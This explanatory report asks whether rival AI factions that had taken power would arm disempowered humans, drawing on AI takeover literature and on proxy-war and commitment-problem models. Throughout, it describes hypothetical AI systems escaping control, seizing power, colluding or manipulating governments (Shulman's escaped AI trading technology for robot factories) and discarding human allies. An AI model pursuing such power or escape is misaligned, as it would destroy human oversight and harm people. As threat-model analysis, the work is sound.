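# Would rival AI factions arm humans? Proxy forces and the risk that they turn on their sponsor

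## The question and the ideas it rests on

Suppose AI systems have taken power from humans and then split into rival groups. Humans survive under one or more of these groups, but they no longer decide much. One group is losing ground to another, or fears it soon will, and considers giving humans weapons, new abilities or self-rule so they can help it against its rival. Would it go ahead, or would it hold back because the humans might later use what it gave them against it?

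The question is about a hypothetical world after an AI takeover, and it matters because the answer could affect whether the takeover would be permanent. If rival AI groups would arm humans to gain an edge over each other, humans might recover some power. But they could also back the losing side, or lose their weapons again once the fighting stopped. If the groups would refuse to arm humans, humans would have one fewer way to regain power, and people today would have more reason to treat a loss of control as permanent.

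Very few authors have written on this exact question. Most of the relevant material comes from philosophical work on AI takeover, research on how AI agents behave towards one another, and the history of states that armed other people to fight their enemies. Applying findings from any of these to rival AI groups requires inferences, some of them large.

### Disempowerment and AI factions

The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates three conditions that "disempowerment" can cover. Domination means that AI systems have an illegitimate ability to make humans do things they would not otherwise do. Incapacitation means that humans lose the capacity to build good lives from day to day, including the capacity to find food and shelter, form friendships and do things they find meaningful. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions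 that shape civilisation.

The three do not always occur together. Bales describes a future in which humans keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems settle the rest of the Milky Way. Those humans are not incapacitated, but they have no say in the broad course of events.

From here on, "disempowerment" means that humans survive but no longer have a decisive say over their own future. This is close to Bales's disenfranchisement, but it concerns the future of humans rather than the shape of civilisation as a whole. People who held part of the galaxy would be disempowered if they kept it only for as long as their AI neighbours allowed, but not if they could defend it. The definition excludes extinction because only surviving humans can be armed. Like Bales's disenfranchisement, disempowerment is a matter of degree, so weapons might give humans back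 some influence without giving them back a decisive say.

Bales assumes that AI systems will acquire great power and asks what would follow. He doubts that they will seek power insatiably, and he regards the case for the most extreme outcomes as speculative. So the starting point is contested even before we consider rival groups.

An AI faction is a group of AI systems that share goals, act together and compete with other such groups. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, the writer Scott Alexander described where the lines between factions might fall, drawing on conversations with Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI. They discussed a future in which AI improves quickly but without a sudden jump, so that no single system gets far ahead of the rest. Kokotajlo imagined that between three and ten companies would be able to train the largest models. Each company would adapt its model to many different jobs.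 If it did so mainly through instructions rather than further training, the model's deepest values would still come from the original training run, and every copy would share them. The natural factions would then be all instances of the OpenAI model, all instances of the Anthropic model, and so on. Copies within a faction might cooperate as closely as insects in a colony. Factions would also make deals with each other, but these would be more like treaties between countries than a common system of law.

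If companies instead retrained each copy for its own job, a model that ran missile defence might end up with different values from a model that ran factories, even if both began as the same system. Factions would then be smaller and more mixed. This matters for arming humans because a faction of identical copies can decide as one and has no dissenting members who might leak weapons or make private bargains, while a loose coalition has the troubles of any human alliance. Alexander presents all this as stories that show how some people think about the future, not as a forecast.

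AI factions might fight even though they could presumably see that fighting is wasteful. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that in the vast majority of real strategic situations, the parties' goals are neither identical nor completely opposed. Each side can gain from cooperation, but also at the other's expense. If neither side knows what the other will do, and neither can make a believable promise to keep the peace, they may end up in a conflict that both would have preferred to avoid.

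Some experimental evidence also supports this. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Rivera and colleagues put AI agents in charge of eight simulated nations. All five language models they tested escalated in some form, even when peaceful options were available. Those models were far weaker than today's, and a simulated crisis is a poor substitute for a real one. More capable systems might also find ways to inspect one another and bind themselves to agreements, which would remove one of the main causes of war. Most results on such methods are still theoretical.

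This work differs from the question about factions in two further ways. Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome in which the parties miss gains they could have shared, which includes overfishing a lake as well as war. A faction would consider arming humans only in the more hostile of these conflicts, where it would accept a loss to weaken its rival. Their subject is also AI agents that people deploy, whereas factions after a takeover would answer to nobody. Applying their reasoning about mixed motives to such factions extends it beyond that subject, but the extension is plausible because the reasoning does not seem to depend on who set the goals.

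### Sponsors, proxies and three ways to empower humans

A sponsor supplies another party, called a proxy, to fight or work against the sponsor's rival. A proxy differs from a piece of equipment because it has aims of its own. Unlike missiles, humans might reconsider which side they are on and form a government after the war.

Empowering humans can take three forms, which a sponsor could combine. The examples here are invented:

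- **Weapons.** A faction gives a human militia drones that can destroy its rival's power stations.
- **Enhancement**, meaning greater mental or physical ability, or knowledge. A faction teaches human engineers how its rival's software works and where it fails.
- **Autonomy**, meaning territory, organisation and self-rule. A faction lets humans govern a border region and keep their own police and army there.

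Humans could gain autonomy and still be disempowered. In one scenario on Astral Codex Ten, humans end up like Native Americans in the modern United States. They have lost the conflict and are poor, with little access to power, but the law protects them and they keep some self-determination. Kokotajlo gave this kind of outcome only about a 5% chance. The AI systems in that scenario tolerate human self-rule because they find a shared legal order useful, not because any of them needs human soldiers. An AI sponsor that granted self-rule because it needed soldiers might withdraw it once it no longer needed them.

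Bales takes a distinction from political philosophy that helps show what a sponsor would be trying to do. "Power-to" is the capacity to carry out a broad range of actions, and "power-over" is the ability to get someone else to act as they otherwise would not. When one party gains power-to, nobody else has to lose any. For example, a researcher who cures a disease becomes more capable, and so do the patients. But illegitimate power-over by definition involves one party dominating at another's expense.

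In these terms, a sponsor wants to increase its proxy's power to hurt the rival without giving the proxy any power over the sponsor itself. This is possible in principle but may be hard in practice, because a weapon that works against one AI faction will often work against another, especially if the two run on similar hardware and depend on the same kinds of power stations and factories.

### What "blowback" means

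Blowback, the usual word for the sponsor's worry, began as American intelligence jargon. In August 1953 the United States and Britain helped to overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddeq, which greatly strengthened the shah, the country's monarch. *CIA Confirms Role in 1953 Iran Coup* (Byrne, 2013) reports that Donald Wilber, one of the operation's chief planners, finished a 200-page secret history of it in March 1954. The CIA routinely prepared such histories for future officers. The Intercept quotes the agency's warning, drawn from the affair, that officers in this type of operation should always bear in mind the "possibilities of blowback against the United States".

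The political scientist Chalmers Johnson brought the word "blowback" to a wide public with his March 2000 book, *Blowback*. He wrote that CIA officials had invented the term for internal use, and he defined it as the unintended consequences of policies that the government kept secret from the American people.

In a December article for the Taipei Times (2000), Johnson dated the word "blowback" to the Carter and Reagan administrations' decisions to arm the Afghan rebels, a quarter of a century too late. By October 2001 he was tracing it to the report of March 1954. Norouzi (2010), in *Chalmers Johnson Talks “Blowback”*, finds it peculiar that a book with that title never mentions the coup in Iran. Timing partly explains the omission, because the New York Times posted a leaked copy of Wilber's history in April 2000, a month after the book came out.

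Johnson's use of the word also shifted, and this matters more than its birthday. At its widest, in the December article, he proposed to stretch it to harm that American policies did to other peoples, such as the Indonesians after the financial crash of 1997, even if nothing ever came back to the United States. In later interviews and books he narrowed it to retaliation for covert action abroad. The examples in Johnson's *Blowback* lie between these and are very mixed:

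- He counts the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie in 1988, which he describes as revenge for an air raid on Libya two years before. Libya was an enemy of the United States and never its proxy.
- He counts the cocaine that the Contras, rebels whom the United States had trained to fight the government of Nicaragua, arranged to sell in American cities. They were proxies, and they did their sponsor harm, but they did not attack it.
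- He counts the bombing of two American embassies in East Africa in 1998, if Osama bin Laden was behind it. Johnson calls bin Laden a former protégé of the United States from the war in Afghanistan, who turned against it in 1991.

Of these, only the embassy bombings resemble what an AI faction would fear from armed humans, and only if Johnson is right that bin Laden had been a protégé. The case that gave rise to the word doesn't resemble it either, because the shah, whom the coup had strengthened, never attacked the United States. His opponents overthrew him in 1979, and the staff of the American embassy then spent more than a year as hostages.

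In this report, blowback is harm to a sponsor that results from its own earlier support or covert action. Turning on the sponsor is narrower and means that the proxy uses force against the party that supplied it. A proxy that ignores orders, deserts or changes sides has not turned on its sponsor unless it also attacks it. If an AI faction supplied humans with drones and they sold them to another faction, which used them against the first, the first faction would suffer blowback, but the humans would not have turned on it.

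A cautious faction would care about both kinds of harm, but they call for different evidence. Armed proxies will look more treacherous than they were if we count everything that went wrong after a covert operation, but counting only armed attacks will miss much of the harm to their sponsors.

### Three possible answers

Bales gives two reasons why an AI system might want power over humans: to use their labour, and to prevent threats such as humans shutting it down or building a competitor. These aims conflict for a faction at war, because the humans most useful against its rival are also the most able to threaten it.

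One answer is that factions would arm humans, since a faction in danger cannot be selective about its allies and a rival might recruit them first. Another is that fear of blowback would stop them, since the humans could still be dangerous after the war, when the faction no longer needed them. A third is that humans would not be worth arming. Bales notes that sufficiently advanced systems would have little to gain from human labour, which they could do better themselves, and little to fear from human resistance.

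Whether rival AI factions would arm humans may depend on when the factions come into conflict. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander expects that any struggle between humans and AI factions would probably last no more than three or four years, after which the AI systems would be too far ahead for human allies to matter.

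## The case that rival AIs would arm humans

Weak parties tend to matter more when the strong are divided. A single AI system that ruled the world and had no use for people could ignore or harm them, but two or three systems fighting each other would have to consider what people might do for their opponents. Most authors who hold some version of this view claim only that humans would keep some influence. The claim that AIs would arm humans is usually an inference from that view.

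### Humans as coalition members

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue in a draft paper, *The Polarity Problem*, that humanity would probably be safer with several superintelligences than with one. Suppose each new AI system has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that the winner shares those values. If many survive, about a tenth of them will share those values, and humans will have some advocates.

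They add a second argument that depends less on the AIs' goodwill. Even if most of the systems do not share human values, humanity "may still wield influence as part of a strategic coalition", much as small states do in international politics. This brief comparison somewhat overstates human leverage. A small state brings a vote, territory and usually an army to its coalition, but disempowered humans might have none of these until a faction gave them some.

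Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn that if the superintelligences fall into long and fruitless wars, humanity may end up as a "civilian casualty", even if many of the systems are friendly. They think a world with several systems becomes safer, compared with a world with one, as persistent conflict becomes less likely. This is a problem for anyone hoping that factions will arm humans, because a faction would do so only during a serious conflict, when humans would be most useful to it but also in the most danger.

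There is also some doubt about whether rival factions would last long enough to need allies. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the first powerful AI attacks as soon as it can, and the second survives only if its defence is ready by then. One system therefore wins outright if

attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how far the second system's development trails the first's. They make a provisional case that attacks will probably take less time than defences, and less time than the lag. In one illustration, someone who expects a lag of months, and attacks and defences that take days, puts the chance of a single winner at 92% or more. So they would prefer a world of several superintelligences, but their own model gives reasons to expect one.

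The model can also show how a modest amount of human help might matter, although the paper does not use it for that. Suppose an attack takes six days, and the defender starts two days late and needs five days to mount its defence. It finishes a day too late and loses. If human crews could cut the defence time to three days, it would finish a day early and survive. These numbers are invented, and it is hard to see how people would save a superintelligence two days unless the work was physical and its robots were elsewhere.

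Alexander reaches the idea of a coalition through a historical question. Native Americans lost their war with European settlers, so why do the surviving tribes still have land and rights? He gives three reasons and asks whether each would protect humans from AI systems:

- Enough Europeans eventually took the tribes' side, or were too squeamish to finish them off. AI systems might have no such scruples.
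- The tribes could do enough damage in a last fight that their remaining resources are not worth taking. Humans could rely on this for a while, but their power to do damage would shrink as AI systems pulled ahead.
- Other vulnerable groups have an interest in protecting the tribes' rights, since a government that stripped one group of its rights might come for them next. Alexander calls this coalitional self-interest the "wild card".

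He calls it that because the historical record is mixed. Europeans brought native peoples into their coalitions when it suited them, as the French did against the British in the French and Indian War. At other times they formed coalitions with each other and enslaved or killed the people they left out. Humans might also be so obviously different from AI systems that every faction could agree to kill them without fearing that it would be next. But a faction that valued humans even slightly might speak up for them.

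Alexander's wild card covers both a shared interest in rights and a wartime alliance. Only the alliance would give a faction a reason to arm humans.

In *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation, Wu (2022) suggests that an AI system that does not care about humans might still block a rival's attempt to exterminate them, if it thought the extermination would help the rival more than itself. Wu also expects that systems busy with each other might leave humans time to recover and quietly build up their strength. Wu does not say that the protector would arm humans, but doing so might take fewer resources than sending its own forces to disrupt a rival's attack.

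### Would AI systems side with each other instead?

All of this assumes that AI systems would not band together against humans. The researcher Matthew Barnett wrote in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* in 2024 that probably no individual AI would ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects AI systems with values unlike ours to join society and campaign for legal rights. In online discussions, he has also argued that AI systems will have conflicts among themselves, as humans do. If so, a future war would be more likely between AI factions, with humans split among them, than between AI and humanity.

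If Barnett is right, each faction will decide whether to arm the humans on its own side, not whether to arm humans in general. But he is describing a world in which people still own property and run institutions. After a takeover, they might have far less to offer either side.

In 2025, the researchers Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden debated a related point in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a post about a detailed AI takeover scenario. Davidson asked why misaligned AIs would collude with each other rather than with a human group. A single faction that sided with the humans could inform on all the others. Humans could also back their promises with legal institutions, while an AI plotting to lie and break the law would have trouble getting other AIs to believe its promises.

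Finnveden was not persuaded. He thought the systems would probably find ways to talk to each other and that humans were unlikely to make a credible offer of a large share of future resources. At some point humans would also be unable to judge which factions were misaligned. AI systems might not need to trust each other's promises if they could arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover. Davidson accepted that superintelligent systems would eventually become competent enough to pursue useful deals, and that humans might not. But he noted that only a few people would need to agree to compensate an AI, and that an AI with modest wants might accept a small offer.

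Davidson and Finnveden were discussing a world in which human institutions still stand and humans are the buyers. After a takeover, a faction would be buying human help and human courts could no longer guarantee anything, so Davidson's argument from credibility mostly fails. His point about breaking ranks is stronger. Factions at war would already have failed to make the kind of arrangement Finnveden expects, so it would be odd to assume they could still keep a joint promise to leave humans unarmed. They might manage it if they all feared humans more than they feared each other.

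### Technology in return for backing

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Carl Shulman described how an AI that had escaped its developers' control might empower some humans for its own ends. If the United States and its allies were ahead in AI, it would approach countries that were behind or isolated, such as North Korea, Russia or China. It would offer them the technology they needed to catch up in exchange for physical infrastructure and workers to build robots or server farms that it would control.

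The governments would have reason to distrust such an offer. Shulman suggested the AI could hand over some things whose benefits they could check immediately. It could also point out that if they refused, somebody else might accept. When Patel said he hoped no government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies, Shulman replied that the AI would have plenty of arguments and could play several governments against each other. He also cited the Spanish conquistadors, whose local allies supplied most of the soldiers who overthrew the Aztec empire.

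Shulman argued that an AI would need fewer human allies if it could strengthen the ones it had. He thought that American forces in the opening phases of the two Iraq wars had inflicted around a hundred casualties for each one they suffered, largely because their weapons were better aimed. An AI that gave a friendly country better sensors and targeting might soon make that country too dangerous to attack.

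So an AI with human allies would have good reason to equip them well, which supplies the step from influence to weapons that is missing from the argument about coalitions. This is less encouraging for humanity as a whole, because a faction might prefer ten thousand superbly equipped people to ten million with rifles, and everyone else would get nothing from the arrangement.

Shulman's AI is still seeking power among human governments, and it wants access to their factories, armies, electricity and legal authority. After a takeover, the factions would hold these things themselves, so a faction with its own robot factories would not need to offer anyone technology in exchange for a server farm.

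Three features of Shulman's account still seem to apply. A faction could offer benefits that people could check before committing themselves, it could warn them that another group would take the deal, and better equipment would make each ally more useful. Whether the faction would have any reason to make the offer depends on what disempowered humans still controlled and what the faction had lost. If a rival drove it out of its data centres and factories, it would be in much the same position as Shulman's escaped AI, with a lot of knowledge and very little hardware.

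An AI that recruits people does not have to reward them for long. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a story in which two AI systems set themselves up as a new government. A sizeable minority of humanity accepts them, hoping to ally with a rising power, and wins a global war against the people who refuse. Once the systems no longer need humans to run the economy, they use humanity and the rest of the biosphere for materials and fuel. The story is only an illustration, and it leaves out the rivalry on which the case for arming humans depends. The two systems rule together, so neither needs to keep people on its side after the war.

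### Competition for people

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, formally models rival AI systems competing for human output. The systems place no value on human welfare, and humans are too weak to punish them. Each system controls its own area and wants the zinc that people there produce. It can trade for the zinc, steal all of it, or "skim", taking little enough that people have no reason to leave. If it steals everything, people permanently move some of their production to a rival's area.

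Let S be what the AI gets in the period when it steals everything, T what it gets each period by skimming, and s what it gets each period after people have left, with S greater than T and T greater than s. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one. Skimming pays at least as well as stealing when

T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ),

which simplifies to

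δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The left side is the future loss from driving people away, and the right side is the extra gain from taking everything now. Suppose stealing brings in 10 units once and then 2 in each later period, while skimming brings in 6 every period. The AI will skim if it values the next period at least half as much as this one. Trading never brings the AI more than skimming, so competition between the systems makes the theft milder but does not get humans a fair price. The result also requires a rival that takes less from newcomers. Thompson suggests that a rival might do so because it is kinder, for instance, or has less use for zinc.

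War would change the AI's incentives in two ways that the model does not cover. People who left would strengthen an enemy as well as depriving the local AI of zinc. If we treat that as lowering s from 2 to −2, the AI will skim even if it gives the next period only a third as much weight as this one. But war might also make the AI less patient. A faction that expects to lose everything next month has little reason to save anything for later, and may take everything its people have. Competition would therefore seem to protect humans best in a long, fairly even rivalry.

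Thompson's last scenario is closer to hiring soldiers. An AI has only one chance to take what humans produce, so humans produce just enough to live on and leave almost nothing to steal. A sufficiently patient AI then pays them in advance for goods they have not yet made. Fighting is similar in one respect, since a faction cannot seize it before it happens. Weapons, training and self-rule could all serve as advance payment.

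The comparison fails in two places. First, a faction might threaten its soldiers instead of paying them. Second, Thompson's humans keep their side of the bargain partly because the AI can take what they have if they default, which would be harder if it had paid them in advance with weapons.

### What humans could supply

Each of these bargains requires humans to have something that a faction lacks. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models two ways humans can affect an AI: by giving it resources, such as labour and chips, and by imposing losses on it. In a war between factions, a sponsor would want humans to give it resources and impose losses on its rival. The possible contributions below are partly inferences.

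- Labour. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that if robotics lags behind, a rogue AI might still depend on human workers, and could pay people or companies to carry out tasks. A faction would lack labour if it had few robots, or if its rival destroyed them faster than it could replace them. A faction with working robot factories would soon stop lacking it.

- Physical presence. People already live almost everywhere. They can mend a cable, open a valve or carry a disk across a border, and they need no spare parts. A faction would lack presence in areas where its rival had jammed its signals or would quickly notice its machines.

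- Numbers. Software is easy to copy, but bodies are not. A faction would lack numbers early on, while chips and robots were scarce, or after heavy losses. Numbers matter less if Shulman is right that a few well-equipped allies can replace many poorly equipped ones.

- Infrastructure that does not depend on computers. A cyberattack cannot disable hand tools, paper records or a person who remembers how to restart a power station. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) examines a related form of dependence, in which humans restore AI systems after failures. If humans prefer to restore the systems that treat them well, treating humans well can serve as a hedge against disaster. The advantage weakens as AI systems learn to restore themselves, or become too numerous for the available humans to look after. A faction would lack this kind of backup if one flaw could bring down all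 its machines at once, so a faction of identical copies might need it most.

- Legitimacy with other humans. People may follow a human leader when they would not obey a machine. A faction would lack legitimacy if it governed people who hated it, or if it wanted its rival's human workers to defect. It could do without legitimacy if it could persuade people directly, though Shulman doubts that AI propaganda would be a magic weapon. Legitimacy is also worth little unless those other humans are useful in some way themselves.

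- Harm to a rival's territory. People who live among a rival's power lines and data centres could sabotage them. A faction would lack a safe way to do this harm if an open attack would bring retaliation that it could not survive. Shulman compares AI factions to lions with neighbouring territories: two that fight may both end up weaker than the ones that stayed out of it. A faction in that position might want somebody else to do the fighting, especially if its rival could not tell who had sent them.

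Most of these shortages would be local or temporary, and a faction with secure factories and enough time could make up nearly all of them. If Alexander is right that any struggle between humans and AI factions would last only three or four years, humans would have little time to sell what they have.

### Why a losing faction has the strongest motive

A losing faction lacks secure factories and time. As its robots disappear and its supply lines fail, it may have only humans left to do some jobs, even ones they normally do badly. It also has less reason to worry that armed humans will threaten it after the war, because without their help it might not survive that long. A faction that expects to win has a future to protect and can be more careful about arming them.

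Even if the losing faction were short of drones, it could still give people knowledge, which is very easy to copy, including designs for weapons they could build themselves. It would also give up little by granting self-rule in territory it was about to lose anyway. Shulman thought that the intellectual property an escaped AI carried might be worth as much as the planet, and a beaten faction could have similar intellectual property to offer.

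But the faction with the strongest motive may be the least attractive sponsor. People would have to ask why they should join a losing side, and whether it would keep its promises if it won. Training them would also take time, and a faction that waited until it was desperate might start too late. It might do better to negotiate a surrender, if its rival would agree to one. So the most likely sponsor is perhaps a faction that can see it is falling behind but still has months to act.

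Its rival would then have to respond, and might arm humans of its own. Alexander describes something similar among native peoples who invited Europeans into their civil wars. When one leader offered the British a foothold in return for military help, the other side had to make a deal with the French to keep up. If humans were the ones receiving help, the same pressure could lead the winning faction to arm its humans after the losing faction armed its own.

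The rival could also respond by attacking the humans before the weapons arrived. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) mentions that humans might try to play AI systems off against each other, which it describes as hard to formalise, and that one misaligned system might confront humans first to get an advantage over another. A faction that believed its rival was about to recruit a human population would have more reason to strike those people while they were still defenceless.

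## The case that fear of blowback would stop them

A faction that arms humans against its rival may later have to fight the people it armed. Political scientists who study states, rebels and armies have worked out most of the parts of an argument that this prospect would stop it. Put together, the argument runs:

1. The things that make humans useful against a rival also make them dangerous to their sponsor.
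2. Humans have aims of their own, which differ from the sponsor's.
3. Victory removes the shared enemy that held the sponsor and the humans together.
4. Neither side can make a promise during the war that will bind it afterwards.
5. A faction that looks far enough ahead will therefore withhold its help.

Each step is open to challenge. Some help, such as a map of the rival's buried cables, works only against that rival. Humans might want only what their sponsor can easily spare, like the Earth in Bales's example. If there are three factions, beating one still leaves an enemy. Promises might hold if somebody could enforce them. The conclusion is probably the weakest step, because a faction could accept all the earlier steps and still prefer a dangerous ally to defeat.

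### Helpers with aims of their own

A principal–agent problem arises when a principal pays an agent to do work, and the agent has different aims and better local information. An employer who cannot watch a worker all day, for example, has to worry about whether the worker is any good and what the worker does unobserved. Salehyan (2010), in *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations*, applies this problem to states that arm rebels in an enemy's country instead of attacking with their own troops.

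A state that arms rebels can fight without losing its own soldiers, and it does not have to govern whatever the rebels capture. Other governments often overlook its part in the war. The rebels also know the ground, and local people are more likely to accept them than a foreign army. But the state gives up some control. Before it commits, it cannot be sure which rebels are competent or share its aims, a problem known as adverse selection. Afterwards, the rebels may keep the money for themselves, fight half-heartedly or ignore instructions. Salehyan calls this agency slack, and in the extreme case the rebels use the sponsor's resources against the sponsor.

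Two of Salehyan's examples show what can go wrong. In the 1960s Jordan hosted and supported Palestinian fighters, who raided Israel without Jordan's permission and provoked Israeli reprisals. They also set up checkpoints and collected taxes inside Jordan, as if they were its government. In September 1970, after militants had landed hijacked airliners in the country, Jordan moved to expel them by force. In the other example, Rwanda armed Laurent Kabila's rebels, who overthrew President Mobutu of neighbouring Zaire, where Mobutu had been equipping insurgents against Rwanda. Once in power, Kabila expelled his Rwandan advisers and armed Rwandan insurgents, as Mobutu had.

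Jordan and Rwanda both suffered blowback, but neither case is a straightforward example of a proxy turning on its sponsor. In Salehyan's account, it was Jordan's government that resorted to force, and Kabila left the fighting to other rebels. Rwanda's experience is perhaps closer to what an AI faction would fear, since it sponsored a war that replaced one hostile neighbour with another.

Sponsors can foresee this danger. Salehyan suggests that they may give rebels "just enough resources to be viable but not enough to prevail". That suits a state that only wants to tire out its enemy or improve its position in negotiations, but not a faction that needs to win, because a human force too weak to hurt its sponsor would probably do little harm to a rival of similar strength.

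Control is also harder when a proxy has several sponsors. UNITA, a rebel movement in Angola, had support from the United States, South Africa and other African states, so it depended less on any one of them. If several AI factions competed for the same humans, those humans would also depend less on any one faction, so the rivalry that gives factions a reason to arm people would make those people harder to control.

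States often sponsor rebels despite all this. In a data set that Salehyan compiled with two colleagues, 134 of 285 rebel groups active since 1945 had an explicit or widely accepted link to a foreign state, and another 30 had an alleged one. So fear of blowback clearly does not stop states in general. But these states were mostly arming people to fight in another country, and those people would have had to cross a border to attack their sponsor. A faction's humans might live among its data centres, in which case a ruler's own army is the closer comparison.

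### What happens when the enemy is gone

An army strong enough to protect a ruler can also overthrow that ruler. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. They have usually concluded that a worse outside threat makes a coup more likely, because the ruler has to build a stronger army to meet it. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that this overlooks the fact that whoever seizes power must then face the same threat.

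In their model, a ruler appoints a general and gives him an army. The general decides whether to attempt a coup, and whoever then holds power must face the outside enemy. Let k be the army's fighting strength, T the enemy's strength, and 1 the strength of the ruler's own guards. The army beats an opponent of strength x with probability k/(k + x). Let b be what the general gets under the present ruler, on a scale where 0 is nothing and 1 is ruling the country himself. Attempting a coup subtracts c from what he gets.

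A loyal general has to win once, against the enemy, to enjoy b. A disloyal one has to win twice, against the ruler and then against the enemy, to enjoy the full 1. He stays loyal when

T ≥ (k/c) × [k/(k + 1) − (b + c)].

With b = 0.25 and c = 0.3, the values McMahon and Slantchev use for their graphs, a general with an army of strength 4 stays loyal if the enemy's strength is at least about 3.3. With an army of strength 9, he stays loyal only if the enemy's strength is at least 10.5. A dangerous enemy can keep even a strong army loyal, but as the army grows, the enemy's strength has to grow faster.

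Once the enemy is gone, T is zero and the general stays loyal only if b + c is at least k/(k + 1). For the army of strength 4, b + c is 0.55 and the threshold is 0.8, so he attempts a coup. McMahon and Slantchev do not follow the general beyond the enemy's defeat, so applying their model to the end of a war is an inference. It suggests that humans armed against a powerful rival would have good reason to stay loyal while the rival remained powerful, and less reason as it weakened. A third faction that was still a threat would postpone the risk of betrayal.

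In this model, a ruler who knows how strong the enemy is can always prevent a coup, sometimes by keeping the army too weak to fight well. Coups happen when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. If the ruler overestimates the enemy and pays for a large army, a general who knows the enemy is weaker can use that army to take power. An AI faction would presumably know more than its humans about most things, but humans working where the rival had jammed the faction's signals might be the first to learn that the rival was collapsing.

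Some evidence suggests that outside threats restrain armies. McMahon and Slantchev report that Piplani and Talmadge found coups were less likely when a country was at war, and that Arbatli and Arbatli found the same for international crises. These patterns fit the model but may also have other explanations, such as soldiers having fewer opportunities to plot while they are fighting. Having an enemy also does not always protect a ruler. Mali's army overthrew its president in March 2012 during a rebellion, and Syria had eight successful coups between 1950 and 1970 while its relations with Israel stayed tense.

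An army can also be disloyal by refusing to defend its ruler. Paine (2022) argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime, and so have little reason to save the ruler from an uprising or rebellion. McMahon and Slantchev assume that a general gets nothing if the enemy wins. If humans instead expected to live about as well under the rival faction as under their sponsor, the rival's strength would not keep them loyal, even during the war. They might change sides or refuse to fight, and either alone could make their sponsor lose the war.

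### Why promises might not help

Even if the humans sincerely promise to live in peace with their sponsor after victory, the sponsor has to consider whether they will want to keep that promise once they are stronger.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates the difficulty with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise not to shoot. They also cannot build trust by trial and error, because trusting wrongly once would be fatal.

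This is a commitment problem, which can arise even when both sides, like the gunslingers, know exactly what the other wants. Fearon uses the same idea to explain preventive wars, in which a declining state attacks a rising one while it still can. The declining state may fear "the peace it will have to accept" once the other side is stronger, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. Similarly, a sponsor could regret arming humans even if they never attacked a data centre. They could demand more land, more electricity or a veto over its plans, and the sponsor might have to give in.

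Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large a shift in power has to be before promises fail. Suppose one side's chance of winning a war is about to rise by D, and a war would destroy a fraction d of whatever the two sides are fighting over. If both care enough about the future, the side that is about to weaken prefers to fight now when

D(1 − d) > d.

If a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a shift of more than 25 percentage points in the chance of winning meets this condition. Suppose weapons would raise the humans' chance of defeating their sponsor from 5% to 35%. The condition implies that the sponsor would rather fight them at once than allow that shift and rely on their promises. Powell's declining state can stop the shift only by going to war, but a sponsor can keep the weapons. It would need some other reason to hand them over, such as a better chance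 of beating its rival.

Handing over weapons slowly might help. Powell describes an earlier model of Fearon's in which each concession makes the other side stronger and leads to further demands. The two sides never fight as long as each step changes the balance only slightly. War can come when one concession causes a sudden jump in power, as control of a mountain pass might. So a sponsor could perhaps supply rifles gradually, but not the one piece of knowledge that would let humans shut down its chips. The peace would still be uncomfortable for the sponsor, because the conceding side in the model avoids war by giving up more and more.

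Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this theory to AI systems and humans. He expects AI systems to be the rising side because they will improve with more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and may improve themselves. Humans would therefore have trouble trusting any bargain with them. Goldstein adds that some bargains themselves shift power. AI systems would become weaker if they agreed to an off-switch, and stronger if humans let them improve themselves. Even partial versions of these bargains would shift some power. Arming humans would be a bargain of this kind, since it would shift power to the humans.

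Goldstein's setting differs from a war between AI factions after a takeover, though. He considers AI systems with roughly human-level power and sets aside far stronger ones, which he thinks would no more need to bargain with us than we need to bargain with ants. After a takeover, humans might be gaining power only because a sponsor was helping them. The sponsor might be gaining power faster than they were, and if it won, it would also take over its rival's factories.

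In that case, the sponsor's promises would be harder to believe than the humans' promises. Humans who expected the sponsor to discard them after the war would have a reason to turn on it early, even if all they wanted was safety. So the sponsor could have reason to fear blowback even from humans who were neither ambitious nor ungrateful.

Human proxies might also make a separate peace. Salehyan notes that as the Cold War waned, the Contras began to fear that the United States would abandon them, which made them more willing to negotiate with Nicaragua's government. A human force that feared being abandoned by its AI sponsor might likewise approach the rival faction before the war ended.

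If the humans fought their sponsor, the fighting might be hard to limit. Goldstein points out that human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose. AI systems may have no cities or civilians, which leaves fewer obvious limits for the two sides to observe. He also expects the two sides to disagree about who would win, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and partly because humans may be overconfident. Humans might therefore revolt against a sponsor they had no real chance of beating.

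### Could the sponsor buy the humans off?

A faction could try to make peace worth more to the humans than revolt. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, this works if the reward is large enough. The general with an army of strength 4 and no enemy left would stay loyal if b rose from 0.25 to 0.5, since b + c would then reach 0.8. A faction that had just won control of its rival's resources might find that increase easy to provide. Goldstein similarly notes that a rising power that benefits from trade may have less reason to upset the present arrangement.

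But a settlement would require the humans to trust the faction not to take the payment back, and the faction to trust the humans not to demand more. It is unclear who would enforce it.

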